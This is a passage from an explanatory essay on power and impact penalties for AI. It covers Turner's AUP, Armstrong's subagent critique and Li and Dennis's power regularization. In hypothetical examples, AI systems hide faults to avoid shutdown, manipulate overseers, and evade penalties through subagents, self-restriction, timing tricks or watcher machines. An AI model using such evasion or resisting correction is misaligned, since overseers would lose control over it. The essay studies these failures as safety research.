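Turner set out a version for such agents in February 2020, starting with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. Money, allies and hidden copies help an AI survive, so its ability to survive is a reasonable stand-in for its power. But a clever AI could build a machine that watched its behaviour and cut its chances of survival back to their old level if the AI ever started pursuing survival for its own sake. The AI could then greatly increase its ability to make paperclips without raising its measured ability to survive.

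His answer was to measure the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. If a paperclip AI has to pay whenever it becomes able to make more paperclips in future, it loses its reason to want power. It also can't keep this measurement constant while becoming much better at making paperclips, because the measurement is its ability to make them. And the designer already knows the goal, having written it. The penalty becomes

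$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\, 0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ is the state that follows a step of doing nothing. The top line is the increase in what the agent could achieve from the next step onwards. The bottom line is what the agent would lose by wasting the present step.

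Suppose a paperclip AI could make 98 more paperclips after an idle step. It could instead use the step to make one paperclip, after which it could still make 98 more, or to build a second machine, after which it could make 100. Ignoring discounting, the most it can make from here is 100, so idling for a step loses 2 paperclips. Making the paperclip brings no penalty, because the AI can make as many paperclips afterwards as if it had idled. Building the machine brings a penalty of $\lambda \times (100-98)/2$, or $\lambda$. The penalty therefore applies when the AI increases the reward it can collect later, not when it collects reward now.

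Turner left the immediate reward out of the comparison because the AI would otherwise be penalised for every paperclip it made. He stopped penalising losses because a cautious plan often means passing up opportunities. He divided by what the AI would lose by wasting a step because he thought the last gains in ability were the most dangerous. An AI might go from achieving 50% of what is possible to achieving 90% just by being useful and taking basic security precautions, whereas getting from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power from people. The second gain is much smaller, so a penalty on the raw difference would hardly discourage it.

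This version no longer measures power in the conjecture's sense, the ability to achieve many different goals. For a paperclip AI, it fully counts a machine that makes only paperclips, even though the machine is useless for anything else. It ignores abilities that don't help make paperclips, but the AI would have no reason to seek those. The change therefore errs on the side of caution for an agent that pursues exactly the goal its designer wrote down.

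In the off-switch level, an earlier form of AUP that didn't simulate later steps disabled the switch at any penalty weight up to 1. The new version did so only at weights up to 0.125. Turner called this a sanity check and left open whether the formula would lead to mild plans in a rich environment. He assigned 65% probability to the claim that, for superhuman agents, penalising growth in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal works better than penalising growth in its ability to achieve other goals.

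### Lowering the penalty until a useful plan appears

Even with a good measure of power, the designer must choose how heavily to penalise gains in it. If the penalty is too heavy, the AI does nothing, and if it is too light, the AI takes over. Turner proposed starting with a very heavy penalty and gradually lowering it until the AI adopts a reasonably useful plan.

Suppose a useful plan brings a reward of 1 and a power gain of 1, while a takeover brings a reward of 5 and a power gain of 10. If the penalty for gaining power has weight $\lambda$, the useful plan scores $1-\lambda$, the takeover scores $5-10\lambda$, and doing nothing scores 0. The useful plan beats doing nothing when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the takeover beats the useful plan when $\lambda$ is below 4/9, or about 0.44. The AI therefore chooses the useful plan when $\lambda$ is between 4/9 and 1.

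If the takeover's reward is 20 instead of 5, its score is $20-10\lambda$, and it beats doing nothing once $\lambda$ falls below 2. The useful plan still scores lower than doing nothing at that point, so a designer who lowers the penalty gradually gets a takeover before seeing anything useful.

| Weight | Useful plan | Takeover with reward 5 | Takeover with reward 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −20 | −5 |
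| 1.5 | −0.5 | −10 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −2 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 16 |

A plan becomes better than doing nothing once the penalty's weight falls below the plan's reward divided by its power gain. As the weight falls, the useful plan therefore reaches that point before the takeover only if the takeover multiplies the power gain by more than it multiplies the reward. The takeover brings ten times the power in both cases, so the method works in the first, where the reward is five times as large, and fails in the second, where it is twenty times as large.

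The useful plan also stays ahead at lower penalty weights than the takeover's own ratio suggests. As the weight falls below 0.5, the takeover starts to beat doing nothing, but by then the useful plan is already better. Turner illustrated this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays \$20 for one hour, and a paper round pays \$45 for four. The paper round works out at \$11.25 an hour, but someone who could mow the lawn instead earns only \$25 more for three extra hours, or about \$8.33 an hour. Likewise, the AI prefers the takeover only if its extra reward over the useful plan outweighs its extra penalty.

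One reader worried that a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$ would be attractive at almost any penalty weight, and thought a fixed limit on impact would be safer. Turner answered that his result assumes a utility between 0 and 1, which rules out such numbers. Suppose a useful plan has a utility of 0.4 and a power gain of 1. A takeover can have a utility of at most 1, which is 2.5 times as much. If the takeover's power gain is 10, it is the best plan only at weights below about 0.07, while the useful plan is attractive at weights up to 0.4.

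The limit on utility helps only if the useful plan earns a good share of the maximum. If all the rewards in the failed example are divided by 20, the useful plan earns 0.05 and the takeover earns 1. These rewards are within the limit, but the takeover still ranks first. An AI rewarded for every paperclip, with no upper limit, is in roughly this position, because any modest plan makes a tiny fraction of the paperclips it could make by conquering the planet. An AI that has to make only 100 paperclips could earn nearly the maximum reward without a takeover. How well the method works therefore depends partly on how the designer writes the task, even though the penalty itself doesn't refer to human values.

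The method also depends on the conjecture. A disaster that brings the AI no power incurs no penalty, so raising the penalty's weight can't make it less attractive. The method covers such disasters only if they are never, or almost never, optimal, as in reading (b).

The designer also has to start at a safe penalty weight and lower it in small steps. Going straight from 1.1 to 0.4 in the first example would skip the useful plan. No particular number is safe in itself, so Turner suggested measuring impact in units of a small act, such as making one paperclip, and starting with a penalty so heavy that the AI would accept no more impact than that.

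The SafeLife experiments did the opposite, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent that met a heavy penalty before it had learned its task would have learned to stand still. That was harmless in a game, but a very capable agent trained this way would be least restrained near the start, when the penalty for gaining power was almost zero. Turner's method avoids this only if the agent can work out its best plan for any weight before it begins to act.

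## What a power penalty would miss and what it would cost

Turner's method of lowering the penalty until a useful plan appears protects people only from plans that bring the AI extra power. Suppose the AI that can choose between a useful plan (reward 1, power gain 1) and a takeover (reward 5, power gain 10) also has a third plan. This plan does the same job as the useful one slightly faster by leaving out a safety step, and its by-product kills millions of people. It earns a reward of 1.2 for the same power gain of 1, so the AI would prefer it to the useful plan whatever the size of the penalty.

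At penalty weight $\lambda$, the useful plan scores $1-\lambda$ and the lethal one $1.2-\lambda$. The lethal plan is ahead by 0.2 at every weight.

| Weight | Useful plan | Plan with lethal by-product | Takeover | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −10 | Do nothing |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −6 | Lethal by-product |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −2 | Lethal by-product |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Takeover |

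As the designer lowers the penalty weight, the lethal plan starts to score better than doing nothing at 1.2, while the useful plan does so only at 1. The designer therefore sees the lethal plan first, and it looks useful unless someone notices the by-product.

The penalty would help if the AI needed extra power to kill people without being stopped. Suppose people would notice the deaths, and the AI would need to gain 1.3 units of power instead of 1 to keep them from stopping it. The lethal plan would then score $1.2-1.3\lambda$, and the AI would choose the useful plan for $\lambda$ between about 0.67 and 1. How well the penalty protects people depends on how often an AI needs extra power to do irreparable harm, which is what the dispute over reading (b) is about.

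A reader of Turner's follow-up post began to raise a similar objection, that an AI might kill someone without becoming more powerful. Turner replied that the AI would have no motive to do so. That answers the objection when killing is a means to an end, but in the by-product case the AI's motive is the extra 0.2, and the deaths make no difference to it.

### Gains, losses and the off-switch

That reader had already dropped the objection after noticing that AUP penalised losses of power as well as gains. An AI that blew up the Earth would lose nearly all of its own abilities, so a penalty on losses would discourage it from doing so. Turner thought that penalising gains alone would be enough.

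Counting losses deters a lethal by-product only if the by-product reduces the AI's ability to do something. The gas from the chemical works damages lungs but not machines. Suppose AUP measured the AI's ability to achieve 100 goals, and only one of them, such as filling a concert hall with singers, required healthy people. Killing everyone would then change the average by at most one hundredth of the scale. The designer could choose more goals that depend on people, but that would be a way of telling the AI what to protect, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Turner's version for very capable agents lacks even this small protection, since it counts only gains in the AI's ability to achieve its own goal.

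The reader also worried that an AI penalized for losing power would want to stay switched on, because being off reduces its power to zero. Turner considered this much less of a problem if the AI is penalized only for gaining power relative to doing nothing, because an AI that people are about to switch off would then incur no penalty for accepting it. The problem is harder when the AI would stay on by default. For example, it might find a fault in itself and know that the engineers would switch it off if it reported the fault. A penalty on losses would discourage it from reporting the fault, while a penalty only on gains wouldn't, although the AI would still lose the rest of its reward for the task.

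Neither version makes an AI fully corrigible, meaning open to correction by people. Turner said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that he wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible. The penalty can make an agent accept being switched off in some settings, but the agent might still manipulate people into not wanting to switch it off. The penalty discourages this only where manipulation is a way to gain power.

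In 2018 Turner had considered changing what counts as doing nothing. The AI would compare each plan with pressing a button that asked engineers to inspect the plan, then waiting a month or two. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the AI down, leaving it with very little power, so going ahead would look like a large gain in power by comparison. The engineers might also notice a lethal by-product that the power penalty didn't cover. By the time of the interview, Turner had grown more pessimistic about using AUP this way.

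Comparing each action with doing nothing can even discourage an AI from repairing its own damage. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, gave Turner an example from a paper by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent opens the front door to go out, and unless it closes the door, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a gain in ability and is penalized.

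Having the agent offset its effects, the obvious correction, can also go wrong. An AI that offset everything might cure cancer and then kill as many people as the disease would have killed. Filan mentioned two ways to limit what the agent offsets. It could offset what the wind does but not what people choose to do, or it could offset the effects of how it pursues its goal but not the effects of achieving it. Turner expected both approaches to become messy and leave loopholes that an agent could exploit.

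### Agents that build other agents

An AI might also bring about a takeover without incurring the penalty. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself, showed how in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020). In his example, a robot in a very long corridor earns its reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves line the corridor, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful.

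To discourage this, the designer penalises changes in the robot's ability to reach a red button, which it can reach only by teleporting from an alcove. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot two moves from an alcove has an attainable utility of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ for the red button, because it needs two moves and a teleport. Moving one step closer would raise this to 0.81. With a heavy enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest alcove.

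Now suppose spare parts are nearby. The robot builds a second robot, a subagent, while staying the same distance from the alcove. Its quickest way to the red button is still to go there itself, so its measured ability stays the same. It then does nothing forever, which brings no penalty, while the subagent enters the alcove and teleports to the blue button. The robot benefits from this plan if walking to the blue button would take over three turns longer than building the subagent.

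In a fuller account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong explained that the loophole exists because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. The agent can therefore evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions, even without a subagent. For example, if walking close to the red button would count as gaining the ability to press it, the robot can first make itself unable to turn and then walk straight past the button.

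Adding the subagent's power to the robot's would require defining a subagent, which Armstrong thought would be very hard. He imagined a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to press the button, and the same is largely true of a subagent with fixed programming. The trick works only if the robot gives up control, because if the subagent would obey the robot's shouted orders, the subagent's abilities would count as the robot's own.

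Armstrong found that penalties on lost power are harder to evade, at least when the designer compares the world with one in which the robot never acted. A robot that gave its only legs to an independent subagent would lose the ability to reach the red button and would be penalised for the loss. Under the same comparison, the robot could use a subagent to evade a penalty on gains. This is a problem for Turner's purpose, because preventing a takeover requires penalising gains.

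Turner called this problem the main open challenge in impact measurement and thought that measuring the AI's ability to achieve its own goal would largely remove it. Armstrong replied that the AI could avoid the penalty through timing. Suppose a paperclip AI needs ten turns to build a subagent. If the AI finishes on turn 10, the subagent restrains it for one turn and then starts making paperclips on turn 12. If the AI pauses once and finishes on turn 11, the subagent starts immediately, also on turn 12. At each turn, building and pausing lead to the same number of paperclips, so the AI incurs no penalty for building. Afterwards, it can stay idle while the subagent takes over.

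Turner accepted that the underlying problem was an agent's freedom to restrict itself, but he didn't think it was fatal, since people had declared AUP doomed before and design changes had resolved their objections. Even so, he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists, assuming the AI really pursues the goal in the formula. A year later, he told AXRP that he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power within the utility-maximising framework, though he still saw some chance that a measure based on the agent's main goal would work.

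### Which abilities to measure

In environments more complex than a grid with two buttons, the designer also has to decide which abilities count. When Turner asked other researchers in 2019 why many of them doubted that impact measures would do much for AI alignment, several gave this as a reason.

Krakovna expected that in the real world, an agent's ability to achieve random goals would depend mostly on things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. An AI that perceived only what people perceive would avoid this, but she pointed out that it might miss a poisonous gas in the room. Filan argued that any plan that involves switching on a computer to do important work will alter the weather, and therefore who meets whom and which children are born. He suspected that a designer who could separate the changes that matter from the rest would already have much of what is needed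 to teach the AI human values directly.

Turner's answer was to write the other goals in the same terms as the task. If the task is about boxes and shelves, the penalty should measure how achievable other goals about boxes and shelves are. That works for ordinary jobs, but it may leave out whatever the designer forgot. For example, if the designer describes a chemical works only in terms of tonnes and temperatures, none of the goals will be about protecting people's lungs.

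Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. Two years earlier, she had argued that this needn't be a serious drawback. A measure is still worth having if it requires less information than a full account of what people want, and researchers already had a method for inferring some of that information from the state of the world before the agent acted. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to break it.

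A penalty on the AI's ability to stay switched on or to achieve its own goal needs less of this information than a penalty on many random abilities. But an AI could evade these narrower penalties by building a machine to watch it or a subagent to act for it.

### The price of holding an AI back

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, asked whether an AI could still read a textbook on materials science under AUP. A second reader worried more about what the AI could then do with the knowledge. If the AI invents an excellent solar cell, its owner becomes richer and more powerful at the expense of competitors, so AUP seemed to this reader to rule out success at anything competitive.

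Turner replied that the penalty applies to the AI's own power, not its owner's. This makes the AI more useful but also means the penalty does not directly stop people from using an AI to gain power or do harm. He conceded that AUP agents would be uncompetitive at many tasks, though he thought they could compete at limited ones such as construction or answering questions.

AIs trained with a power penalty also couldn't guard the world against other AIs. An AI would need a lot of power to stop a dangerous rival, and the penalty discourages well-meaning AIs from gaining power as much as it discourages harmful ones. So people would have to rely on every developer of very capable AI to use a heavy enough penalty.

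Turner doubted that they would. In his AXRP interview, he described the penalty's weight as a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. Each developer would be under pressure to turn the knob up a little more than the others, and just one turning it too far could be enough for disaster. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 40%.

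The researchers who replied to Turner in 2019 doubted that an impact measure could be both safe and useful. Shah thought it was hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful work. Wei Dai noted that AUP aims to prevent only catastrophic side effects, so an AI that was safe only because of AUP might still do a lot of lesser damage. People could then justify using it only for something as important as preventing a worse disaster, not for designing a better gadget.

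Turner also quoted Paul Christiano, who expected the world to go wrong gradually, as AI made it change faster than people could follow. They would want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technology, all of which are meant to have large effects. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more impact than the intended ones. A power penalty would partly distinguish the two when an AI seizes control, but would hardly do so in gradual disempowerment, where each system might gain little power and people would still lose theirs.

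By the end of his series in 2020, Turner was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research mainly for clarifying ideas such as impact and power.

### Limiting the damage one agent can do to another

Later work penalized an agent's dependence on others rather than its own abilities. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one agent's power over another as the most it could reduce the other's expected reward by departing from its usual behavior for one step, while everyone else behaves as usual.

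In their simplest game, a player chooses between an ambitious action worth 3, which the other player can reduce to 0, and a cautious action worth 2 whatever the other player does. If the first player penalizes this power by subtracting $\lambda$ times the amount the other player can take away, the ambitious action is worth $3-3\lambda$ and the cautious one is still worth 2, so the cautious action is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

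Li and Dennis then trained two agents to cook soup in a simple video game. Each had its own distant pot, and they shared a closer one. They could make eight soups if both used their own pots. If one used the shared pot, they could make nine, but then the other could ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. Agents trained only for reward earned about 105, compared with about 94 for agents trained with a direct penalty on power. With the penalty, the total damage they could do to each other over all steps fell by more than half.

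In a more dangerous version, the ingredients were chemicals, and a wrong mixture caused an explosion that reduced the reward by 100,000. The direct penalty again lowered the reward by about 10%, and it cut the possible damage from over 100,000 for each agent to less than 140. A second method made the other agent hostile at random moments in training. It didn't reliably remove the danger, because the hostile moments were too rare to learn from. The direct penalty has the practical drawback of requiring a simulator that the researchers can rewind to see what a hostile action would have done.

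This approach protects the agent that uses it from the power of others. In these experiments, both agents wanted the same thing, so the tests cover failures and sabotage, not an AI with a wrong goal. People could use the approach to decide how much to entrust to an AI. A government that followed it would not put all of the country's farmland under one system, and a city would keep some of its water engineers, even if this were somewhat less efficient.

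A power penalty would not help with the chemical works. Once the works routinely releases the gas, a hostile act could hardly make things worse, so its measured power over people is close to zero. Li and Dennis acknowledge that, by their definition, any agent whose every action does the same harm has no power.

Measuring what people can do would cover that case. Filan asked Turner why AUP measures the robot's abilities, when a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it. Turner answered that a person's possible actions are hard to quantify, so he used the robot's abilities as a proxy. That proxy misses the harm at the chemical works, because people lose abilities there while the robot keeps all of its own.

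Suppose the designer could measure people's abilities after all, and the lethal by-product reduced them by 10 units. A penalty of more than 0.02 per lost unit would outweigh the plan's extra reward of 0.2, so the useful plan would score higher. But the AI would have to predict the deaths, and the designer would have to decide whose abilities count and how to add them up. That decision brings back part of the problem of specifying human values.

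| Harm | Penalty on the AI's gains in power | Li and Dennis's limit on power over others, used by people | Penalty on people's lost abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Covered, unless the AI evades the measurement | Partly, because the AI starts with less | Covered |
| Undetected gas from the chemical works | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the AI can predict the harm |
| Farmland AI that stops growing food | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
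| AI that tells someone how to make a plague | Not covered | Not covered | Only if it counts what users do with the answers |
| Gradual disempowerment | Hardly | Partly, because people stay less dependent | Partly, because each AI contributes only a little |

### Safeguards for the other harms

If the conjecture is only partly true, a designer has reason to keep the power penalty and add other protections for harms that don't depend on power. A penalty on side effects is the natural choice for harms that are by-products of a plan. In the example of the lethal plan, any penalty that lowered its score by more than 0.2 without changing the useful plan's score would make the useful plan better at every weight on the power penalty. A measure such as relative reachability could do this without a list of things to protect, because many states can't be reached from a world without people. But it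 would have to count the states that matter to people heavily enough, and a penalty broad enough to catch every side effect might leave the AI unable to do anything.

Another possibility is to make the AI pursue its goal less hard. Abram Demski, who also answered Turner in 2019, preferred this to impact measures, because an AI that searches hard for the best plan tends to find whatever the penalty leaves out. He granted that an AI that searches less hard could still cause a catastrophe through negligence. If it picks at random among 100 good plans for running the chemical works, and 30 of them lack the filter, it will release the gas 30% of the time. That is better than always releasing it, but it isn't reliable protection.

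Inspection suits the chemical works better, and is most effective when combined with a power penalty. The risk of discovery can make the AI install the filter, and the penalty discourages it from evading the inspectors instead. Inspectors can then catch harms that the penalty doesn't cover, if they know what to test for. Where harm comes from authority that people have handed over, the remedy is to hand over less and keep reserves, such as stored food. An AI that answers dangerous questions needs limits on its answers, because the danger doesn't come from the AI's own power.

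How a designer should divide effort between improving the power penalty and preventing other harms depends on how much of the danger comes from power-seeking and how well the penalty works. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without safeguards is 20%, and power-seeking accounts for nine tenths of it. A perfect penalty would reduce the chance to 2%, all of it from other causes, so further work on measuring power would be wasted. If the penalty worked only half the time, the chance would be 11%, with 9 points still coming from power-seeking. The designer would then do better to close loopholes such as Armstrong's first, unless the other harms were much easier to prevent.
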